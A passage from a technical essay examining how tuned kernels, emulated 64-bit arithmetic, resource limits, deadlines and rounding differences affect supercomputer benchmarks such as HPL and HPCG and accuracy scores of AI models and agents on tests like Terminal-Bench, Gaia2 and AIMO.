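A newer version, Ozaki-II, uses remainders instead of slices. Every whole number from 0 to 104 has its own combination of remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7. To multiply 8 by 12, the method takes their remainders, (2, 3, 1) and (0, 2, 5), multiplies them in pairs, and takes remainders again to get (0, 1, 5). The only number in the range with those remainders is 96. Ozaki-II does the same with larger divisors, such as 255 and 253, after scaling the matrix entries to whole numbers. It needs one small matrix multiplication per divisor, which means 15 or 16 for 64-bit accuracy,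 according to Świrydowicz and colleagues.

### Whether emulated arithmetic should count

Whether emulation counts could change a chip's standing. Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, cites about 33 teraflop/s for the native 64-bit vector units of NVIDIA's new Rubin GPU and about 200 for emulated DGEMM. Wccftech's *AMD MI430X Is The “Highest Performance” FP64 GPU Ever Built* reported that AMD's upcoming MI430X offers up to 200 teraflop/s natively. Rubin would look about equal to the MI430X on DGEMM if emulation counted, but about six times slower on 64-bit work that emulation can't help.

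Świrydowicz and colleagues measured both kinds of DGEMM on three current GPUs. These are the best emulated speeds for the most demanding settings they timed, with the native speed at the same matrix size, in teraflop/s:

| GPU | Native DGEMM | Emulated DGEMM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 64 | 136 | 2.1 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36 | 131 | 3.6 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 1.1 | 74 | 67 |

If HPL ran as fast as gemm alone, matching the lowest score on the November 2026 TOP500 would take about 2,600 GB300s with native arithmetic and about 40 with emulation. NVIDIA's *hpc benchmarks*, the page for its ready-made benchmark software, tells users to expect low HPL performance on this generation of chips and offers Ozaki-II emulation for them, but TOP500's rules would not accept a score obtained with that emulation.

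A good argument for accepting emulated DGEMM is that users have the same software. NVIDIA added Ozaki emulation to cuBLAS, its BLAS library, in October 2025, and the survey *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes it as accessible to anyone. NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* reports that Quantum Espresso, a widely used materials science program, ran 1.5 times as fast from start to finish with emulation set to preserve full accuracy. That speedup is far above SPEC's 1.75% threshold, so emulated DGEMM plainly helps real applications as well as benchmarks.

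However, NVIDIA ran Quantum Espresso on an RTX PRO 6000, a card with very slow 64-bit units. Schwarz and colleagues report that emulation speeds up DGEMM by as much as 13.2 times on that card but only 2.3 times on the GB200. Quantum Espresso would presumably gain less on the GB200 too.

Accuracy is a weaker objection than it first appears, though Świrydowicz and colleagues found a case that breaks Ozaki-II. They multiplied the columns of one matrix by random powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which leaves the exact product unchanged. Native arithmetic still gave the same answer, but the emulated answer got worse as the range of powers widened and was eventually badly wrong, even with 16 divisors.

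But that test used a research code with a fixed number of divisors. NVIDIA's system first checks how many bits the matrices need, and switches to native arithmetic when emulation would be unsafe or slower. Schwarz and colleagues ran it on tests that numerical analysts had designed to detect inaccurate BLAS routines. It matched native accuracy, and the checks added less than 10% to the running time. Emulation can also be more reproducible. In the AMD team's own experiment, Ozaki-II gave identical results on all three GPUs, while native results differed slightly between chips.

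A stronger objection is that much scientific work isn't matrix multiplication. Świrydowicz and colleagues profiled eleven applications and benchmarks in fields such as fluid flow, molecular dynamics and reactor physics, and DGEMM did not dominate in ten of them. The eleventh was evidently AMD's version of HPL. The team estimates that emulation suits less than 10% of supercomputing work. The sample is too small to support that figure, and it leaves out programs that do depend on DGEMM, such as Quantum Espresso. AMD also sells the rival native hardware. But the basic point is hard to dispute, since emulating gemm does little to speed up a program that seldom calls it.

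Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, argues that FP8 emulation could eventually handle most other common kinds of scientific calculation. The argument rests largely on a performance model and has exceptions. Given the current overhead of conversion, Matsuoka would leave multiplication of a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros) by a vector to native hardware. Three-dimensional Fourier transforms, which many simulations use, would run at most at a fifth of the speed that memory allows.

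Emulation also has drawbacks that peak speeds don't show: it takes more memory and slows small multiplications. Two 40,960-by-40,960 matrices and their product take up 37.5 gigabytes, and Ozaki-II raises the total to between 100 and 120. On the MI355X, emulation was slower for matrices smaller than about 4,096 by 4,096. Świrydowicz and colleagues found that the size that matters is the inner dimension, the length of the rows and columns multiplied together. In HPL's gemm this is the block size, which was only 384 on Aurora. An emulated HPL would probably need much wider blocks to reach the speeds in the table.

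The ban on emulation seems right for a single ranked list. HPL already gives gemm more weight than most scientific programs do, and counting emulated results would raise some chips' scores many times over without making the chips any faster at most other 64-bit work. The ban does hide useful information from people whose programs depend on DGEMM, but a separate list for emulated results would provide it.

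The rule's wording could use an update, though. It mentions emulation with integers, but the fastest method on the GB300 uses FP8, a floating-point format. The general requirement for 64-bit operations presumably excludes that method too.

### HPL-MxP and HPCG

Low-precision solving with refinement already has its own list, HPL-MxP. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) describes a program that does the LU factorisation in low precision and then refines the solution until it passes HPL's accuracy check. The score is still HPL's operation count divided by the total time, including refinement, although most of the operations are no longer 64-bit. The task is also easier because the program generates matrices that are safe to factor without partial pivoting, so the machine doesn't have to swap rows across its network.

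LineShine placed fourth on this list in June 2026 with 7.92 exaflop/s, 3.6 times its HPL speed. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) attributes this modest gain to the machine's design without GPUs. DataCenterNews Asia Pacific reported that El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora took the top three places. On an earlier list, Aurora scored 11.6 exaflop/s and Frontier 11.4, according to IT Brief New Zealand, although Frontier is a third faster on HPL. HPL is therefore a poor guide to which machine would be fastest at low-precision work.

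Entrants have also caused trouble in HPL-MxP by changing the task. *HPL MxP*, a critical note on the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood's website, points out that nearly all the time in a large run goes on the low-precision factorisation, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the score, even though the machine solves the same problem to the same accuracy. Entries using 8-bit numbers upset the ranking when they began to appear around November 2025, and the organisers set a minimum of 16 bits. NVIDIA had just added 4-bit support to its version of the benchmark, according to the company's *Release Notes*.

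Ordinary tuning also makes a large difference on this benchmark. In 2021, when it was called HPL-AI, NVIDIA reported that a new release of its software ran it 2.6 times as fast on 1,024 A100 GPUs as the previous autumn's version. The gain came from better load balancing, faster communication, lower-precision data transfers and newer maths libraries.

HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient), by contrast, works on a sparse matrix with at most 27 nonzero entries in each row. Such matrices arise when a simulation divides space into a grid and each point interacts only with its neighbours. The program starts from a guess and improves it over a fixed number of rounds, multiplying the matrix by a vector in each round. This multiplication uses each matrix entry only once, so memory speed limits HPCG, and a better gemm would hardly help.

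All the machines look much slower on this test. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) gives these results for June, in petaflop/s:

| Machine | HPL place | HPCG place | HPL score | HPCG score | HPCG as share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 1 | 1 | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 2 | 2 | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku | 9 | 3 | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |
| Frontier | 3 | 4 | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
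| HPC7 | 6 | 5 | 572 | 5.95 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 4 | 6 | 1,012 | 5.61 | 0.6% |
| CHIE-4 | 21 | 8 | 135 | 3.76 | 2.8% |

LineShine also leads on HPCG, so whatever tuning went into its HPL run, the machine is fast at a very different kind of work too. El Capitan and Frontier also keep their order. Aurora is 2.3 times as fast as Fugaku on HPL, but Fugaku is nearly three times as fast as Aurora on HPCG. JUPITER Booster, fifth on HPL, had not submitted an HPCG result.

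Most of the programs Świrydowicz and colleagues profiled were limited mainly by memory speed, which suggests HPCG is closer than HPL to typical scientific work. HPL is a fair guide for programs that spend most of their time on large dense matrices. For other programs, the choice of benchmark can matter more than the differences in tuning between neighbouring machines on the list. Switching from HPL to HPCG changes Fugaku's speed relative to Aurora by a factor of more than six, whereas the percentages of peak in the part of the TOP500 examined earlier differ by a factor of less than two.

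### MLPerf and AI hardware

MLPerf Inference, a speed test for AI hardware, uses two divisions to separate tuning from changes to the task. In the closed division, everyone runs the same trained model. Entrants can write their own kernels, decide how to group users' requests, and convert the model's weights to a shorter number format, but they can't retrain the model or prune its weights. The open division allows retraining or a different model, and MLCommons lists its results separately.

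The accuracy target for a closed entry is usually 99% of the score of the model's reference version. Shorter number formats can speed up the system but make the model less accurate, and the target limits that loss. Without it, an entrant could use numbers so short that the model's answers became useless.

TOP500 is stricter than MLPerf about number formats. It doesn't accept 8-bit emulation even if the solution is just as accurate, while MLPerf accepts 4-bit arithmetic if the answers stay good enough. Both rules make sense. Companies that serve language models use short formats, so a test that required long ones would measure something few customers need. HPL's 64-bit rule keeps its scores comparable with decades of earlier results and relevant to the needs of scientific programs.

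Software changes alone raised NVIDIA's MLPerf results on unchanged hardware by up to 2.7 times in one round and 1.6 times in the next. Serving a language model leaves a lot to tune. For example, engineers can combine several kernels into one to avoid trips to memory, or use separate GPUs for reading prompts and writing answers. The models also change every year or two, so engineers often have to redo this tuning, while HPL's algorithm has stayed much the same for decades.

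The LINPACK comparison fits AI speed benchmarks well, because MLPerf and HPL both time a fixed task that depends heavily on vendor-tuned matrix multiplication. Premise 3 therefore holds here for kernels and other hardware-specific software, and so does premise 4's claim that the dependence is of the same kind. If anything, MLPerf results depend more on tuning. A 2.7-fold gain from software, although a vendor's best case, is larger than the whole spread in percentage of peak among the TOP500 machines examined earlier. The difference between an old MLPerf result for one chip and a new result for another may therefore reflect months of software work as much as the chips themselves.

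## When a faster kernel can change an accuracy score

A LINPACK score and an accuracy score come from quite different divisions:

- LINPACK score = ((2/3)N³ + 2N²) / running time
- accuracy score = right answers / questions

Once N is chosen, only the running time can change the first score. Time doesn't appear in the second at all.

If a vendor released a gemm that returned exactly the same numbers twice as fast, a LINPACK score would at most double. It would rise by 64% if gemm had been taking 78% of the running time. A model's score on GPQA-Diamond would not change, because the model would give the same 198 answers in less time.

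A new kernel can still change an accuracy score if it rounds slightly differently, uses a much coarser number format, or is faulty. If the test limits the time, memory or money available for each attempt, the score can change even when every number the kernel returns is the same.

### What a deadline adds

In a hypothetical example, an agent needs 400,000 tokens to finish a programming task and has one hour. At 80 tokens per second, it gets through 288,000 tokens and fails. At 120 tokens per second, it can finish in about 56 minutes. The same model doing the same work scores nothing at the slower speed and can score full marks at the faster one.

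That example puts the task right at the limit and assumes a 50% difference in speed. Tuning a single kernel usually gives a much smaller speedup. If gemm takes 60% of each step's time and becomes 10% faster, a step takes 0.4 + 0.6/1.1 = 0.945 of its previous time, so about 5.8% more tokens fit before the deadline. If doubling the tokens would add 3 points to the score, 5.8% more tokens is log₂(1.058) = 0.081 of a doubling and adds about 0.24 points, or half the value of one GPQA-Diamond question.

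On LINPACK, the same speedup, with gemm again taking 60% of the run time, would raise the score by 5.8%, enough to move a system ranked around 50th on the TOP500 up about three places. A gemm that took no time would multiply the LINPACK score by 2.5 but add only about 4 points to the accuracy score.

Agents also spend time waiting for programs to compile and files to download, and a faster gemm doesn't shorten those waits. If the waits take up half the hour, the gain falls from 0.24 points to about 0.12.

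The assumption of 3 points per doubling matters a lot here, and real values vary widely. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) gives the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that could write at most 4,096 tokens per answer, and then at most 8,192:

| Test | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 88.0% | 87.7% | −0.3 |
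| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 57.7% | 62.3% | +4.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 13.7% | 23.3% | +9.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 48.9% | +25.6 |

At the AIME rate, 5.8% more tokens would add about 2 points. But 4,096 tokens is a very low limit for a reasoning model on competition problems, and each further doubling presumably helps less once most answers fit. These limits were also set in tokens, so a faster kernel can't relax them. The results only show how steeply accuracy can rise with a limit that is cutting answers off.

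The time limit often doesn't constrain the score. A small speedup helps only those attempts that would have reached the right answer just after the deadline. *AlphaDiana* (2026) re-scored recorded attempts by three models at questions with checkable answers, some with a scaffold and some without. It applied 17 shorter time limits to the same attempts and counted a right answer as wrong if it arrived late. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, system and benchmark, at least one of the shorter limits preserved 99% or more of the accuracy. The last stretch of the allowed time therefore contributed almost nothing to accuracy in those combinations, although we can't tell from this result how far the limits could have been cut.

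### Anthropic's experiment with memory and processors

Models run into limits more often on agent benchmarks, where they may work for an hour or more inside a container, an isolated environment with its own allowance of memory and processor power. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands in such a container, each with a recommended allowance.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a 2026 experiment that began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in Anthropic's computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The cluster killed any container that exceeded the recommended resource allowance, even for a moment, while the service behind the public leaderboard allowed brief excesses.

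Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks throughout. The main results were:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | no clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

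The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if resources had no effect. Anthropic prevented almost two-thirds of the crashes by raising resources to three times the recommended amount, without clearly changing the score. Most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway, because the agent had run into the memory limit while following an approach that wasn't going to work.

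Above three times, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, more than 2 points of that rise must have had another cause. Anthropic attributes it to agents being able to use methods that the limits had ruled out, such as installing large libraries or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

In one task, bn-fit-modify, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing the usual Python data-science packages. Others write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. Both approaches can work without a memory limit, but under a tight one, the container runs out of memory while installing the packages, before the agent has written any of its solution.

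A momentary spike in memory use has little to do with whether the agent could do the task, so preventing the crash it would cause removes an error from the measurement. But raising the memory limit far enough for a wasteful method to succeed changes the task itself. Both versions of the task are valid, since someone might reasonably want to know which models can use memory efficiently, but their scores shouldn't be compared with each other.

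Anthropic also tried SWE-bench, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software. On 227 problems with ten attempts at each, giving the containers five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. One would expect a smaller effect because these tasks need less memory. On Terminal-Bench, the effect was in the same direction for other Claude models but varied in size.

The company advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the resource settings are documented and matched. That seems sensible for agent benchmarks, because scores differed by just under 2 points across moderate resource settings, and ordinary sampling error adds another 1 or 2. The advice doesn't obviously apply to GPQA-Diamond, where the model only writes an answer and no container can run out of memory.

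Anthropic got the 6-point difference by changing the memory and processor limits of the containers where the agents' commands ran. Those containers are separate from the GPUs that ran the model, so the difference isn't an effect of kernels. A faster gemm wouldn't have helped an agent install a data-science package in a container with too little memory. For premise 3, the experiment is good evidence that computing resources can affect an accuracy score, but it isn't evidence about tuned matrix multiplication.

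### Slow serving under a time limit

A model's serving speed can affect its score when the time an agent spends waiting for the model to generate text counts toward the task's time limit. Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because its service responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure the effect.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) has firmer figures. It gives Terminal-Bench 2 scores for 13 models, all run with the same basic scaffold, first with the usual limits on memory and agent time and then without them. Every model did better without the limits, by 5.6 points on average. Eight of the 13 are enough to show the spread:

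| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 79.1% | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| Grok 4.2 | 52.4% | 56.4% | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.4% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so each model's gain is a rough estimate. The two weakest models gained the least, perhaps because more time doesn't much help an agent that can't solve the task. GPT-5.2 rose from ninth to fifth among the 13 models.

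Most of the gain came from a few projects that kept timing out, including one to build the video game Doom for a MIPS processor. The logs contained evidence that the agent lost time to slow, irregular responses from the servers running the models and to failed requests that had to be resent. They also contained signs of slow downloads when several tasks shared a machine. Serving speed can explain only part of the gain, and because the researchers lifted the time and memory limits together, we can't tell how much.

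In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 19 combinations of model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark, and found that more than half of the failed attempts had run out of time. With some scaffolds, the share was about 68%.

Those figures overstate what extra time could achieve, because an agent still working at the deadline may be hopelessly stuck. Extending the limit gives more useful evidence. When the researchers did this, a 20-point gap between two scaffolds running GPT-5.4 closed, and a 30-point gap with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points. This suggests the slower scaffold had trailed mostly because it ran out of time.

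This is strong evidence that a deadline can turn a difference in speed into a large difference in accuracy. However, that speed was the whole agent's, including how many steps it took and how long its commands ran. A slow inference stack would also use up the available time, but making gemm a few per cent faster would help only attempts that were within a few per cent of finishing.

The benchmark's organisers have since removed most of this problem. According to the announcement of Terminal-Bench 4.0, they followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that don't affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. The agent in the invented example could generate its 400,000 tokens within that limit at 14 tokens per second.

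Even with eight hours, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes timed out. It used 21.6 billion tokens over its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A faster stack might help Sonnet 5 a little, but using fewer tokens would help more.

Timeouts can affect plain question-and-answer tests too. When Epoch AI compared companies serving the same open models on GPQA-Diamond, a few responses reached the default ten-minute limit, and it counted errors that persisted after several retries as wrong answers. It found that GPT-OSS 120B needs a limit of more than 32,000 tokens to take this test properly. A 32,000-token response takes over ten minutes below 53 tokens per second, so a slow provider could lose marks on the longest answers. For its published results, Epoch AI normally repeats failed questions until the errors are gone.

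### Tests where the world doesn't wait

In tests where speed is part of the task, the effect can be very large. Gaia2, from *ARE* (2025), puts an agent in a simulated world of email, shopping and other apps, and one category of its tasks requires the agent to act at the right moment. Normally, the simulated clock advances by the time the model took to write its response. *ARE* also runs these tasks in an "instant" mode, in which every action counts as one second no matter how long the model takes to respond.

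Claude 4 Sonnet scored 8.2% with the normal clock and 26.7% in instant mode. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort went from 0% to 34.4%, overtaking Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-5 had the best policy for these tasks but took too long to carry it out. With the normal clock, GPT-5's score on the timed tasks fell from 5.2% at minimal reasoning effort to 2.3% at low and 0% at high, although raising the effort increased its score on search tasks from 26% to 80%.

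These are upper limits on what faster serving could do, because no amount of tuning could make a reasoning model respond instantly. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of more realistic speeds in *RoboClock*, using their benchmark of 60 simulated robot tasks, such as pressing an emergency stop within three seconds of a warning. A model generating 35 tokens per second can produce about 100 tokens in that time, while one generating 1,000 per second can produce 3,000.

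The researchers reran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at assumed speeds from 35 to 3,000 tokens per second, calculating the time for each response as its number of tokens divided by the speed. The success rate rose with speed from 5.7% to 18.0%, but improved little above 1,000 tokens per second. The success rate of a weaker model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, stayed near zero at every speed because it could rarely do the tasks even when the clock was paused for its responses.

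This is the clearest evidence that serving speed alone can change an accuracy score. It also lets us check the earlier arithmetic. Going from 35 to 3,000 tokens per second is about 6.4 doublings, so the 12.3-point gain averages 1.9 points per doubling. At that rate, the 5.8% speedup from a better gemm would add about 0.16 points, even on a test designed to penalize delay.

With the simulated world paused while the models thought, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.0% of episodes and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 18.2%. With the clock running and each model used through its company's ordinary service, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 3.0% and Gemini in 8.2%. Gemini led at least partly because it needed fewer calls, typically three in a successful episode compared with six for GPT-6 Astra, but Zhao and colleagues note that the results also depend on how fast each service was.

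Premise 4 comes closest to being right about tests like these. As in LINPACK, a faster kernel raises the score by finishing the same work sooner. That needn't make the score misleading, since a robot that presses the emergency stop too late has failed. But the score describes the model together with the service that runs it, so it can go out of date when the service changes. The same is true of *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. Its main result is how long the agents take, which depends on conditions at each provider during the test.

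*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes plotting success against the deadline, at a stated level of computing power, so that readers can see how much of a score depends on speed. It also suggests a measure that counts the agent's turns instead of seconds, so a faster GPU doesn't change the result. If a button stays on the screen for four turns and the agent presses it on the second turn, the agent has (4 − 2 + 1)/4 = 75% of its window left.

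### Limits on money

Under a spending limit, a faster kernel allows a model more tokens only if it makes them cheaper. Suppose an evaluator allows $2 per task and tokens cost $5 per million, so the limit buys 400,000 tokens. If better software lets a provider serve 5.8% more tokens on the same hardware, and the provider passes on the whole saving, the $2 buys about 423,000. But the provider could also keep the price the same, and then the tuning would not affect the score.

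Price differences between models usually matter more. On Gaia2, Claude 4 Sonnet cost roughly three times as much as GPT-5 at low reasoning effort for about the same accuracy, though it was much faster. *ARE* therefore argues for reporting success per dollar. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends publishing the cost of each attempt and each verified success, along with the prices used, because the amount of text or work per token varies between models.

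An evaluator who wants to limit effort without rewarding faster hardware or software can cap the number of tokens instead of the running time. A token cap still favours models that reach an answer in few tokens.

### Competitions on fixed hardware

The accuracy tests most like LINPACK are competitions in which every entrant gets the same machine and the same deadline. In the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Progress Prize, on the competition site Kaggle, entrants submit software that must solve 50 difficult mathematics problems in five hours without outside help. The score is the number of right answers, but an entrant who makes a model run faster can use the time saved for longer reasoning or more attempts at each problem.

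For the second competition, Kaggle provided four of NVIDIA's small L4 GPUs. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) describes how NVIDIA's winning team got 34 of the 50 problems right with a 14-billion-parameter model. To make the model faster, the team stored its weights in shorter number formats and added a small "draft" model called ReDrafter, which predicts up to three tokens ahead. The main model checks these predictions together, which takes little longer than producing one token because fetching weights from memory takes most of the time. All three predictions were right about 65% of the time.

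The team measured each version on problems from two years of the AIME, an American mathematics contest:

| Version | Tokens per second | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 210 | 82.7% | 66.7% |
| 8-bit integer weights | 315 | 82.7% | 66.7% |
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 310 | 83.3% | 68.7% |
| FP8 with ReDrafter | 554 | 81.3% | 71.3% |
| 4-bit integer weights | 436 | 72.7% | 60.7% |

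In these trials, each answer had a fixed allowance of tokens rather than seconds. The version with ReDrafter ran 2.6 times as fast as the 16-bit version and scored about the same, as the accuracy formula would lead one to expect. (The 4-bit version lost accuracy because its numbers were too coarse, not because of its speed.)

Speed mattered in the competition because the team allowed only 350 seconds per problem, plus some time saved on easier ones. The model's solutions averaged about 12,500 tokens in a separate test. If the speeds in the table are totals for all the attempts running at once, 350 seconds was enough for about 15 solutions of average length with the fast version but only 6 with the 16-bit version. The software took a majority vote among its attempts, so the extra ones had some value. The team reported no competition score for the 16-bit version, so it is unknown how many more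 problems the extra attempts solved.

These gains are much larger than those from a slightly better gemm. NVIDIA's *How to Achieve 4x Faster Inference for Math Problem Solving* reports that, in a similar setup on two H100 GPUs, FP8 and ReDrafter together raised the speed from 34.6 to 138.5 tokens per second. If each doubling in speed adds 3 points, as assumed earlier, this fourfold increase would add 6. In a competition like this one, tuning the whole inference stack could plausibly decide the winner.

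The winners may also have seen the same effect in reverse. Late in the competition they trained a model that did better in their own tests, but they never got a high score with it on Kaggle. They later found that it wrote about 10% more tokens per answer, which under a time limit is much like running on a 10% slower stack. This was only one of several possible explanations, and scores varied a lot between submissions.

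The third competition gave entrants a single H100. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on that hardware, with the same software and eight attempts per problem. GPT-OSS 120B averaged 39.3 correct answers out of 50 over 21 runs, and the smaller GPT-OSS 20B averaged 31.0 over three. Changing the prompts usually moved the larger model's score by about 2 problems, and no prompt change reliably improved it.

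Nitarach also tried 32 attempts per problem with the smaller model, and the score fell to 26. Nitarach's explanation is that each attempt gets less time when 32 of them share one GPU. The percentage of attempts that were right did fall, from 61% to 52%, but it was also low, at 54%, with only three attempts, when each had more of the GPU to itself. The results are too noisy to show how much the time mattered.

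Memory was as important as speed here. The larger model's weights fit in the H100's 80 gigabytes only because a short number format reduced them to about 75 gigabytes. At 16 bits each, they would have needed 234 gigabytes. Without software that could run the short format, an entrant would have had to use a smaller model, which meant about eight fewer right answers in Nitarach's comparison.

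## Rounding differences between kernels

Two kernels can do the same matrix multiplication and return slightly different numbers, because a computer rounds after each addition and the kernels add in different orders. This doesn't affect a LINPACK score as long as the solution passes HPL's check. But a language model's next token depends on these numbers, so a difference in the last digit can change that token and then the rest of the answer.

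### Why the order of addition matters

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it first gets 1.004 and rounds it to 1.00. The same thing happens with the next two numbers, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, one pair gives 1.00 and the other gives 0.008. Together they make 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. (The exact sum is 1.012.)

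Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, which keep few digits. The two common ones, BF16 and FP16, divide their bits differently between range and precision:

| Format | Total bits | Bits for the fraction | Next number after 1 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 7 | 1.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 16 | 10 | 1.00098 | 65,504 |
| FP32 | 32 | 23 | 1.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

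BF16 covers the same range as FP32 but in much coarser steps. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the total is 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first. If the sum starts with 1, the total is exactly 1, because each small number is less than half a step and is rounded away. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

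Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum, often of thousands of terms, and a gemm kernel can add those terms in many orders. To keep a whole GPU busy, it may divide one sum among several processor cores and then add their partial results, much like adding in pairs in the example above. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPU kernels divide the work according to the size of the input. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library selects from many gemm kernels, depending on the GPU and the matrix shapes, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). The matrix units in different generations of NVIDIA chips also round differently internally.

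These differences are therefore a by-product of tuning. A library that always added in one fixed order would avoid many of them but would be slower.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

Under greedy decoding, a small error matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two runs of the same model on the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap in the first run corresponds to a difference of about 0.125 in the raw scores, which is a single BF16 step for scores between 16 and 32, so one rounding step may have been enough to change the word.

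Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the condition exactly. If the leading token has raw score z₁ and another token has z₂, and rounding changes them by e₁ and e₂, the other token overtakes the leader when

e₂ − e₁ > z₁ − z₂.

For example, two tokens with scores of 3.00 and 2.99 switch order if rounding raises the lower score by 0.02 and leaves the higher one unchanged.

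Du and colleagues found that switching TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, between BF16 and FP16 typically changed a raw score by about 0.026. They compared 59 answers that changed with 41 that didn't. At the point where an answer first changed, the top two scores were almost always very close, and in 30 of the 59 cases they were exactly tied in BF16. In the answers that stayed the same, the typical gap between the top two scores was 5.9. The errors accumulated inside the model were about the same size in both groups, so the gap between the top scores mattered far more than the amount of rounding.

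Once one token changes, the model's input is different from then on, so later tokens can change even where the top candidates weren't close. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens will probably encounter several near-ties. Many of the resulting changes are harmless, since replacing "the" with "that" seldom turns a right answer into a wrong one.

### How other people's requests change the result

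Commercial services often give different answers to the same prompt even with greedy decoding, which should give the same answer every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He, argues that a common explanation, that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results every time. The operations that depend on which core finishes first are usually absent when a model is only generating text.

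According to the post, the main cause is the changing load on the server. The number of requests that a server handles together, called the batch size, affects how its kernels divide up their sums. Someone who sends the same question at a quiet time and at a busy time may therefore get different rounding, even though no information passes between users. A kernel is "batch-invariant" if a request gets exactly the same numbers whatever else is in the batch.

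Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy decoding. The responses included 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

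To solve this, the lab made the order of addition independent of the load. For ordinary matrix multiplication, it used one kernel configuration for every batch size. Attention was harder because its sums grow with the length of the text, and splitting them saves a lot of time. The lab fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number, so a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

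More recent work suggests that batch size matters mainly because it changes which kernels the software chooses. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) reports that when the choice of kernels stayed the same, Qwen3-8B gave matching probabilities for 99.3% of tokens whether it processed 8 or 256 texts at once. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) also trace the problem to kernel selection, and report that the source code does not show which kernels will agree. In one part of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, 18 tuned configurations gave exactly the same numbers as the fixed one, but in a test of attention, two versions that differed only in block width disagreed on 31 of 32 probabilities.

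### Twelve ways to run the same model

Two runs can produce different texts and still get the same score. To find out how much scores vary, Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under greedy decoding. Two were reasoning models, which write out long solutions, and two were ordinary chat models. They ran each model in all 12 combinations of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32).

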